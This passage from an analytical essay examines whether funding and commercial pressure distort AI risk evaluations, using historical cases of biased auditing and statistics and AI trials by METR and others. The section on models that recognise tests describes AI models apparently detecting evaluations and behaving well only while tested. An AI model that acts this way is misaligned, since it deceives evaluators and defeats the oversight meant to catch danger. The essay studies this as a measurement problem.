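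A better way to use disagreement is for each lab to admit several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them report where their conclusions differ. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks labs to do this. Anthropic has started by working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But the forum's members would need to recruit some sceptics, because twelve organisations with similar funders could easily share the same assumptions.

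### Scientists who understated a danger

Researchers who study a threat do not always exaggerate it. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues compared past climate projections with what had happened since. Warming had roughly matched the projections, but several of its effects had arrived faster. Between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the central projection had been less than 2. The IPCC's main sea level projections in 2007 left out possible future increases in the speed of ice flow because scientists could not yet model them well.

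Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for a shocking result than for a dull one. Critics had also accused climate researchers of alarmism for decades, which gave them another reason to choose lower estimates.

The paper interprets selected cases, and there are counterexamples. The same 2007 report, for example, wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. But the paper shows that a field can understate a danger even when its funding depends on public concern. AI researchers now face similar accusations from the president and the Pentagon. A tester at a government institute who is unsure whether to write "likely" or "possible" may choose "possible" so that officials don't call the finding doomerism.

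### METR's slowdown trial

One way to test the charge that researchers exaggerate AI's dangers is to look at what they publish when a result goes against their fears. One of METR's concerns is that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. That concern would be less urgent if AI did not help good programmers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), all at METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR, which relies on donations, paid the developers $150 an hour.

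| Change in time per task when developers could use AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The estimate is fairly rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might still help people on small or unfamiliar projects. But METR published a result that neither donors worried about AI nor AI companies would have hoped for, and newspapers around the world reported it. That attention slightly weakens the case as evidence that METR resisted pressure, since a surprising result can help an organisation's reputation as much as an alarming one.

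Experts greatly overestimated how useful AI was, which supports part of the sceptics' case. But grants for AI safety probably don't explain the error. The economists had no obvious stake in AI risk, yet their average forecast was almost the same as the machine learning experts', and the developers made the same mistake about their own work.

The result is now badly out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial were finishing tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included a small slowdown. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they were no longer willing to do without AI. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Citing the 19% slowdown as evidence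 about current AI is a mistake that METR had warned against.

### The trial with 153 novices

The hypothetical evaluation in the first section used written questions to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the real danger in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off.

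The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy that works to prevent biological catastrophes. The Forum might be expected to prefer a reassuring answer and Sentinel Bio a worrying one. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. That board would have been a natural place to apply pressure, but there is no sign that either funder did. The team had registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did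 not know which group had produced them.

The researchers could also have led with more alarming results. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If the team had been free to choose its main outcome late, as heart researchers once were, it might have announced that AI helps novices grow cells. Instead, the paper leads with the null result and labels as post hoc the later analysis that suggests a modest benefit.

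The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 could not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the tasks were much harder than planned and very few people did. The 95% interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as the internet group to being 2.6 times as likely. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. Both rates were far too high, but the trial can't rule out a ratio that large.

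One of the two senior researchers, Luca Righetti, works at METR, so people from the organisation that critics accuse of alarmism had leading roles in both trials. Two honest publications do not prove that the whole field is honest, but METR and the foundations could give stronger evidence by listing every study they have started or funded, with its result, so that outsiders could see whether reassuring findings go unpublished.

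The biology trial also doesn't settle what today's models can do. Participants mostly used models released by June 2025, all of which the labs have since replaced. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with current models and easier tasks would be more informative than further debate about who funded it.

### Why the two pressures do not cancel

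If donors push evaluators to overstate danger and labs push them to understate it, the two pressures are unlikely to cancel out, because labs have far more money and leverage. The RAND grant to METR was worth $10 million, whereas Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in a single round in March 2025. Labs can also withhold access and redact evidence, while a donor's leverage lies in refusing to renew a grant. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees, but the agreements the company signed with four assessors in November fell short of this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

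Public forecasters and commentators face different pressures. They don't need a lab's permission to put the chance of extinction at 80%, and a forecaster who does so will get more interviews than one who puts it at 0.4%. The officials' complaint is therefore more plausible for predictions of catastrophe than for tests of particular models, where the strongest pressure usually comes from the company that wants to release the model.

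Even equal pressures would not reliably cancel out. Suppose a donor's influence raises a danger score by 0 to 20 points and a lab's influence lowers it by 0 to 20. The score would be right on average, but a particular report could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction, and its readers would not know which. The missile estimate of June 1961 lay between the Air Force's figure and the Army and Navy's, and it was still more than ten times too high.

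A foundation mostly influences which dangers researchers study, while a lab mostly influences what they can see and publish. Suppose a foundation pays for a study of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, and nobody pays for one on whether it could help criminals rob pensioners. The lab that built the model then removes the most informative evidence from the pandemic study. The public gets a vague report about the first danger and no report about the second.

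## What a reader can infer from a report made under pressure

Readers of a report on AI risk seldom know how much pressure its authors faced, but they can still treat it as evidence by asking how likely the authors would have been to write the same thing if the truth were different. If a tester would call a model safe whatever the tests found, readers learn nothing from the statement, even when the model is safe.

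### How much a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a report should change a reader's mind. Take a factory whose auditor reports that it is within the pollution limit. If V stands for "the factory breaks the limit" and C for "the auditor's report is clean", the rule is

P(V | C) = P(C | V) × P(V) ÷ P(C)

where P(V | C) means the probability of V once the reader knows C. In words, take the chance that a violator gets a clean report, multiply it by the share of factories that are violators, and divide by the share of all factories that get clean reports.

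The pollution audits in Gujarat provide real numbers, because engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Among plants that hired their own auditors, Duflo and colleagues found that 59% were over the limit for airborne particles, while the auditors reported only 7%. Suppose all of those 7% really were violators. Out of every 100 plants, 52 violators then received clean reports, along with the 41 plants that obeyed the limit. A violator's chance of a clean report was 52 in 59, or 88%, so

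(0.88 × 0.59) ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.56

For a reader who knew nothing else about a plant, a clean report should have lowered the estimated chance of a violation from 59% to 56%.

A report of a violation was far more informative, since on the same assumption it raised the probability of one from 59% to 100%. Alarming reports remain informative when pressure favours reassuring ones, which is one reason to believe OpenAI's admission that Astra had reached the Critical level.

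Clean reports became much more useful when the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked their work. This finding is based on figures for all eight air and water pollutants.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that break the limit | 44% | 38.5% |
| Chance that a violation gets a clean report | 65% | 14% |
| Clean reports that are false | 34% | 8% |

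The last two rows are minimums because they assume that auditors never falsely reported a violation, which is not quite true. For the air pollutants alone, auditors under the new system reported about 70% of readings as within the limit, while the engineers reported 73%.

Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI lab, because outsiders have not repeated enough of any lab's tests to know how often it would clear a dangerous model. A reader can still try different values for that rate. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the lab would always clear a safe one, a clean report should lower the 20% to about 2% if the lab would clear one dangerous model in ten. It should lower it only to 14% if the lab would clear 65% of dangerous models, the rate at which the plants' own auditors cleared violations. People who disagree about a system card may differ only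 in how often they think the lab would clear a dangerous model.

### Correcting for a known bias

If readers know roughly how far pressure has shifted a figure, they can adjust for it. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, tested whether ordinary people do this. In December 2012, almost six years after Argentina's government began falsifying its inflation figures, they added an experiment to an online opinion poll with 3,138 respondents.

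Some respondents received no information. The others read one sentence that put annual inflation at about 10%, 20% or 30% and attributed the figure to either an official indicator from INDEC or an unofficial one from consultancies and research centres. All six messages were true. For example, the official 10% came from the consumer price index and the official 30% from wage growth, which local economists often used as a stand-in for inflation. Respondents then estimated inflation over the past year.

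| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate after an official figure | Average estimate after an unofficial figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who saw no message estimated inflation at 28.3% on average. Unofficial indexes had been running about ten points above the official one, so a reader who corrected for the gap should have treated an official 10% like an unofficial 20%. Respondents did almost exactly that, averaging 28.6% when shown the official 10% and 28.9% when shown the unofficial 20%. They also treated an official 20% much like an unofficial 30%. They still took INDEC's figures into account, since a higher official figure led them to a higher estimate.

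The size of these effects is uncertain. In earlier work, the same economists found that only about half of the reaction in such experiments was genuine learning. Some of the rest may come from people shifting their answers towards a number they have just read. The respondents were also richer and better educated than most Argentines, and a far smaller share of them had voted for the government, although weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results.

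Argentines had advantages that readers of system cards lack. They had lived with the false figures for years, they could compare them with several other indexes, and the gap between the false figures and the other indexes was fairly steady. No outside index shows how far a lab's published results are from the truth, and the bias could easily differ from one test to the next.

### Why silence should count as bad news

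A lab under pressure may publish nothing, which leaves readers no figure to correct. Economists have argued that this should not matter much. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) makes this argument about a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, using a proof that Milgrom described as essentially Sanford Grossman's.

Suppose five labs each know their model's safety score, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model is average, a 3. The lab with the 5 gains by publishing. The four silent labs now average 2.5, so the lab with the 4 publishes too. That lowers the silent labs' average to 2, so the lab with the 3 publishes, followed by the lab with the 2. Only the lab with the 1 stays silent, and everyone can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, governments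 would never need to require anyone to disclose results.

The inference depends on strong premises, most of which fail for AI labs. Dranove and Jin (2010) list many of these premises in *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*.

| Premise | AI labs |
|---|---|
| The lab knows its result | Not always, because it may never have run the test |
| Readers can verify what the lab publishes | Seldom before release, when only invited testers can use the model |
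| Publishing costs nothing | No, because a result can help attackers, rivals or people suing the company |
| Quality has a single scale | No, because a model can be harmless in biology and dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Readers know what range of results to expect | Only roughly, because each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had |
| Readers assume the worst about silence | Often not, according to experiments |

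The most advanced labs may have the most to lose by publishing warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can warn the public about a dangerous ability only by revealing how far its research has come. A rival may respond by investing sooner. In the model, this hurts advanced labs more, so they withhold reports more often. A leading lab's silence could therefore mean that it is withholding news of a real danger to protect its lead. A confidential channel that reaches fewer people can make each warning much less likely to provoke a rival.

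A developer's silence is also harder to interpret when some developers don't test. Suppose 100 developers have one model each, and 20 of the models are dangerous. Half of the developers run the relevant test, and they publish only good results. Forty developers then publish and 60 stay silent. Ten of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, and 50 never tested, though ten of those 50 also have dangerous models. A silent developer's model therefore has a 33% chance of being dangerous (20 in 60). If 90% of developers ran the test, only 28 would be silent, and the chance would rise to 71% (20 in 28).

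A law requiring labs to publish every result could lead them to test less if it did not also require testing. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from collecting information. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all.

Readers can infer more from a missing report if they know that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible contract that would let a developer block an outside evaluator's findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Readers could then distinguish that developer from one that had never tested. They can infer much less when reports are withheld regardless of the result. After officials reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments, readers could infer almost nothing about a particular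 model from the lack of a report, because the order covered both good and bad findings.

### How people responded to silence in an experiment

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the unravelling argument with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, senders should have reported every number above 1, and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

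Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s. Hiding a 2 was the right choice. When the sender was silent, receivers who did not learn the true number after each round guessed about 2.25 on average. In another version, with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.4, while the average hidden number was 2.6.

Receivers made mistakes of about the same size when the stakes were ten times higher. Statistics on how often senders had reported each number did not help them either. Many people who hid low numbers shrewdly as senders were still too trusting when they became receivers. Learning the true number after every round almost eliminated the overestimates by the last 15 rounds.

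Readers of a system card are like receivers who get no feedback, since they rarely find out what a lab left out. Feedback may also explain why the Argentines did so much better, because they saw prices rise every time they went shopping. In addition, they only had to adjust a published figure.

Most of the participants at Harvard were undergraduates playing an artificial game, and a specialist whose job is to read system cards is probably more suspicious than they were. But Jin and colleagues also cite evidence from real markets. Films that studios withhold from critics before release tend to be worse, and audiences don't fully allow for this.

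### Signs of pressure and their innocent explanations

Readers can also look for patterns that pressure tends to produce. Each one has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All the errors favour one side | The analysts share a mistaken assumption | Whether people with no stake make the same errors |
| Results bunch just inside a threshold | People do only what they must to pass, or officials chose a limit that most could meet | Repeat measurements by someone else |
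| Results improve just after a dismissal or just before a launch | New managers fixed real mistakes, or the team finished its improvements in time for the launch | Whether results also improve at other times |
| The method changes without explanation | The old method was out of date and nobody thought to explain | Results under both methods |
| The figure differs from an outside measurement | The two methods measure different things | Whether the outside method matches trusted figures elsewhere |

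Honest errors are seldom independent. Forecasters with nothing to gain underestimated AI on one question after another, probably because they made the same assumption about the speed of progress each time. Ten independent errors would all fall on the same side of the truth only about once in 500 times, but ten errors with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Bunching can be a sign of careless work as well as concealment. The plants' own auditors in Gujarat reported too many particle readings just under the limit and too few very low ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one, so some auditors probably invented readings for plants that were well under the limit. If a lab's last five models all scored between 55% and 59% on a test with a threshold of 60%, someone outside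 the lab should repeat the test.

At INDEC, several signs appeared together. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January 2007 to 0.4% in February, just after the government took over the office. INDEC also announced changes of method that it never explained and stopped publishing some of its detailed price series. The one-month fall could have been chance, but the missing explanation was more suspicious, because an office correcting a real mistake would have had good reason to explain the correction.

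Several signs of pressure are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Suppose each sign is twice as likely to appear under pressure as without it, and a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a report was made under pressure. Three independent signs raise the suspicion to 47%. But if a lab replaces an outdated set of tests shortly before a launch, that one decision produces an altered method, suspicious timing and a break with earlier results. Together these count as a single sign and raise the suspicion only to 18%.

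### A test missing from a system card

Suppose a lab tests how well its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the model's system card reports a score just below the lab's threshold. The lab then releases a more capable model, and the new card doesn't mention the test. Readers could face a case like this whenever a lab releases a model.

A lab that drops a test from its report on a new model may have an ordinary reason. It may have found a better test or moved the results to a separate report, or the specialists who ran the test may have been busy. The more often the lab drops tests for such reasons, the less suspicious a reader should be. Suppose the reader initially gives the model a 20% chance of crossing the threshold the test checks for, and thinks the lab would leave out a bad result half the time. If the lab would leave out a good result only 10% of the time, the omission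 raises the chance to 56%. If it would leave out a good result 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 24%.

A reader can estimate that ordinary rate by counting the tests dropped over the lab's earlier cards and checking what replaced them. Labs often have a good reason to drop a test on which every recent model scores close to the maximum. In this case, the previous score was close to a threshold, which is when another result would be most useful. The lab also already had the questions and the scoring method, so it is harder to believe that it never ran the test than if the test had been new to it.

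A company that leaves information out of its public reporting may not be breaking any promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework mentioned sharing information with the government about models with critical abilities, but did not commit the company to publishing its evaluation reports when it deployed a model. An omission under such a framework is weaker evidence of concealment than one that violates a written commitment.

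Readers also have reason to be careful with the tests a report does include. In a second version of his argument, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A minister who reads only the summary of a long system card is in the buyer's position.

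The quickest way to find out why a test was omitted is to ask the lab. It could answer without revealing anything dangerous by listing every test from the previous card and marking each one as repeated, replaced or dropped, with a reason. If the lab refuses to provide even this list, readers have more reason to be suspicious than the omission alone gave them.

### The cost of distrusting everything

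Readers who ignore every report made under pressure also lose the true ones. Gujarat's regulator believed the audits were unreliable, so it gave most of them only a cursory review. The clean reports were indeed unreliable, but the few auditors who reported violations were probably telling the truth, and the regulator could have acted on their findings. Ignoring clean reports would have been a much bigger mistake under the new system, where up to 92% of them were correct.

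Distrust can also spread to honest sources. Cavallo and colleagues noticed that Argentines responded almost twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to lower inflation, even when the news came from an unofficial source. Between September 2008 and July 2009, the main unofficial measure of inflation fell by 13 points, but the public's median expectation fell by only seven. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people who were used to falsely low official figures had become suspicious of any low figure, though they had no data from before the manipulation to test this.

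In the United States, where there was no comparable manipulation, 32% of households in one survey did not trust official inflation statistics. On average, their inflation expectations were 50% higher than those of households that trusted them.

If readers distrusted every report, labs would have less reason to run careful tests, which cost more than careless ones and would be believed no more. Readers should also believe clean reports from a lab that lets an independent team repeat a random fifth of its tests more than those from a lab that refuses. Otherwise the first lab risks exposure without gaining credibility, and has less reason to allow the checks.

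## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

Most of the evidence on distortion and its remedies comes from price indexes, factory chimneys, wars and railways. Applying it to AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. Pressure distorted conclusions in other fields.
2. People who report on AI risk face the same incentives.
3. The same incentives will produce the same kinds of distortion.
4. Safeguards that worked in other fields will work for AI.

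The remedy for factory auditors may not work for AI evaluators, even if both are under the same pressure.

### What the famous cases leave out

The Saigon ceiling, Argentina's price index and the Challenger launch are well known because something went wrong and outsiders found out why. The record mostly leaves out distortions that nobody discovered, which makes distortion look rarer than it is. It also leaves out offices that reported honestly under pressure, an omission that has the opposite effect.

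Suppose officials put pressure on 1,000 reports and distort 100 of them, and outsiders discover a third of the distortions. Historians then have about 33 cases to study, and pressure succeeded in all of them, although it succeeded in only one in ten of the 1,000 reports. Historians would have the same number of cases if pressure had distorted 600 reports and outsiders had discovered one in 18.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also lead to wrong explanations. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed all three times.

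Economists have estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden. The share of companies committing fraud equals the share that get caught divided by the chance of getting caught, but normally nobody knows that chance. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After the Enron scandal of 2001, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for more fraud. If, for example, frauds that began before the scandal came to light at 3% of these companies and at 1% of others, then normal scrutiny exposed at most one fraud in three.

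Their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate depends on Andersen's clients being no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier research had found no sign that they were. The figures also include alleged frauds, and companies almost always settle such cases before a verdict. Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Anyone who knew only the famous scandals would therefore miss most of the fraud, and also the roughly 90% of large companies that were not committing it.

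Nobody has made a similar estimate for official statistics or safety tests. Historical cases can still show how pressure distorts results, though not how often. Collier and Mahoney note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias are often about the right frame of comparison. To find out how a ceiling on enemy numbers changed an intelligence estimate, a historian needs the cables from Saigon, not a random sample of estimates.

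Some of the evidence comes from routine work rather than scandals, including the Gujarat audits, the bond ratings of the 1970s and the budget forecasts of 33 countries. Even these samples probably exaggerate the problem, because researchers may be more willing to spend years studying a system they already suspect. The historical cases still show that pressure can distort conclusions, and in Gujarat it hid most violations, but they don't provide an average rate of distortion that anyone could apply to an AI lab.

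### Who loses when a safety claim is wrong

The similarity of incentives is easier to defend. A lab has a launch date, as NASA did, and an evaluator who hopes for another invitation is in much the same position as an auditor who hopes to keep a client. The company under review also often has most of the expertise. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this work perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

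Despite such famous failures, commercial flying in rich countries has an exceptional safety record. Brundage and colleagues attribute this partly to the industry's own interests, since people who fear a crash don't buy tickets. AI companies have a similar interest in preventing harm to their customers, such as an agent deleting a client's files. They have less to gain from protecting everyone else, including someone who never used a chatbot but dies in a pandemic it helped to start. The incentive to play down the most serious risks may therefore be stronger in AI than in aviation.

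### Dangerous ability has no agreed unit

Two honest teams measuring inflation or soot can compare their results, because inflation is the change in the price of a stated basket of goods and engineers measure soot in milligrams per cubic metre. For AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't write down what a model must do to pass or fail.

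*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but a one-point rise might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one.

This matters because some thresholds depend on amounts. Under Anthropic's policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall abilities improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's redacted assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted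 version. Because there is no agreed scale for "twice as fast", Anthropic and Cotra can each defend their answer without falsifying anything.

The labs are still looking for a shared measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the companies split text into tokens of different sizes. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 units. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its error per token is 0.70. If the second splits it into 170, its error per token is 0.54. With a limit of 0.68, only the second company would appear to have crossed it.

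The companies could correct for this by dividing the error by the number of letters instead. A harder problem is that the measure covers only the first stage of training, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable in later stages. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that they do not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

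Tests of specific tasks have a different problem. To show what its model can't do, a lab needs tasks that the model fails, and these can be expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, so an expensive new test may not stay difficult for long.

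Tasks that require judgment stay difficult for models longer, but they are harder to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Outsiders have no answer key for checking that assessment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

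The contrast with older fields is real but easy to exaggerate. Measuring inflation also depends on conventions, and Argentines were still arguing in 2026 about what belonged in the price basket. Some of the dangers from AI can also be tested fairly directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "threat simulations" that, like the trial with 153 novices, compare people with and without a model's help. Observers can agree on whether a novice finished a task even if they disagree about how capable the model is in general.

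Labs have no less incentive to understate danger when there is no agreed measure of it, but they would probably do so differently. Argentina's officials had to publish a false number to get the one they wanted, whereas a lab can choose a milder question, a shorter test or the more favorable of two interpretations, and defend each choice. Distortion in AI is therefore likely to come more from such choices than from forged figures, which makes it much harder to prove. Labs can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it admitted that Astra had reached the Critical level. The similarity to the historical incentives is a reason to check a lab's choices, but not evidence that any particular report is distorted.

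### Models change faster than rules

A price index can use the same method for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Some companies have updated a model while outsiders were still testing it, which made the earlier results useless. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had no director for its first two years. A similar delay at an AI evaluator would probably span many model releases, since OpenAI released three in September 2026 alone.

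This objection is strong against writing particular tests or thresholds into law, but weak against rules about people and institutions, which go out of date much more slowly. A law that stops labs from choosing their own auditors would not need to mention any model, so it would apply to new ones without amendment. For audit findings, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state their assumptions and that a finding lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds.

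Labs also hold most of the expertise and the only copies of closed models, so outsiders often depend on someone inside to tell them where to look. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, while investors, auditors and the stock-market regulator could not be relied on to do so. The study leaves out any fraud that an auditor prevented, so it may undervalue auditors. It still supports protecting employees who talk to outsiders, because people with access to information were more likely to speak up.

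### Models that recognise a test

An honest evaluator can also be wrong because some AI models show signs of knowing when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The engineers in Gujarat did not have this problem, since measuring smoke does not make it cleaner. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

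Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The evaluator is honest and would catch every dangerous model that behaved normally during the test. If 30% of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, a clean report should lower the reader's estimate only to 7%. A second evaluator would not help if the model recognised both tests.

Such an error would have happened without any pressure, so it is not distortion, but it makes distortion harder to detect. If a model passes its tests and then causes harm, outsiders may suspect an innocent evaluator of leniency. An evaluator who was lenient could also blame the model. A lab under pressure can also choose, in its own favor, how much effort to spend on making a test look real.

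Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is a partial precedent for AI models that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the company admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised official tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Evaluators could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday use, although the lab holds those records and they become available only once people are using the model. Deterrence would also work less well than it does for carmakers, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose.

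### Which safeguards need a result that someone can check

The missing measures are the biggest problem for the assumption that safeguards from the historical cases will work for AI, because some of those safeguards depend on comparing a report with a result that others can check. Other safeguards only protect the people who write the report or the way they publish it.

| Safeguard | Does it need a checkable result? |
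|---|---|
| Auditors assigned at random | Yes, because without repeat checks an assigned auditor can still be careless or take a bribe |
| A second measurement | Yes, and both teams must measure the same thing |
| Scoring past forecasts | Yes, and the result must arrive soon enough to be useful |
| Tests and pass marks fixed in advance | Partly, because a dated document shows whether the lab kept to its plan but not whether the scores are true |
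| Publication deadlines | No |
| Removal protection | No |
| Recorded dissent | No |

Safeguards that don't need a checkable result are the easiest to apply to AI, but the evidence that they work is weaker, partly because their effect is hard to measure without such a result. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings kept the auditors honest and also let researchers measure how much their honesty had improved. Nobody can measure in that way how often protection from removal has kept a conclusion from being changed under pressure. A recorded dissent is useful immediately because it shows readers that the experts disagree, but the State Department's dissent on Iraq became a famous success only after inspectors had searched the country.

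Gujarat's repeat checks could carry over to AI because a second team can confirm a result without agreeing on how to interpret it. In the hypothetical biology test, the second team could confirm that the model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly even if it disagreed that 60 is the right threshold. The lab would have to give that team the same version of the model. Repeating the test would not show what the score means or whether the model behaved normally.

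Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. Suppose five labs each put their yearly chance of causing one at 1%, when the true chance is 5%. Five years without a catastrophe would be 78% likely at 1% and 28% likely at 5%, so it would be only weak evidence that the labs were right. If a catastrophe did happen, the correction would come too late. Smaller incidents are more useful for checking forecasts because they are more common, and Brundage and colleagues note that in aviation and nuclear power near misses are often early warnings. But a lab that predicts small incidents well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

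When nobody can check a conclusion, having two teams write up the same evidence separately can at least show how much the conclusion depends on who wrote it. If one team finds the risk low and the other finds it serious, readers will know not to rely on either report alone, even though they can't tell which is right.
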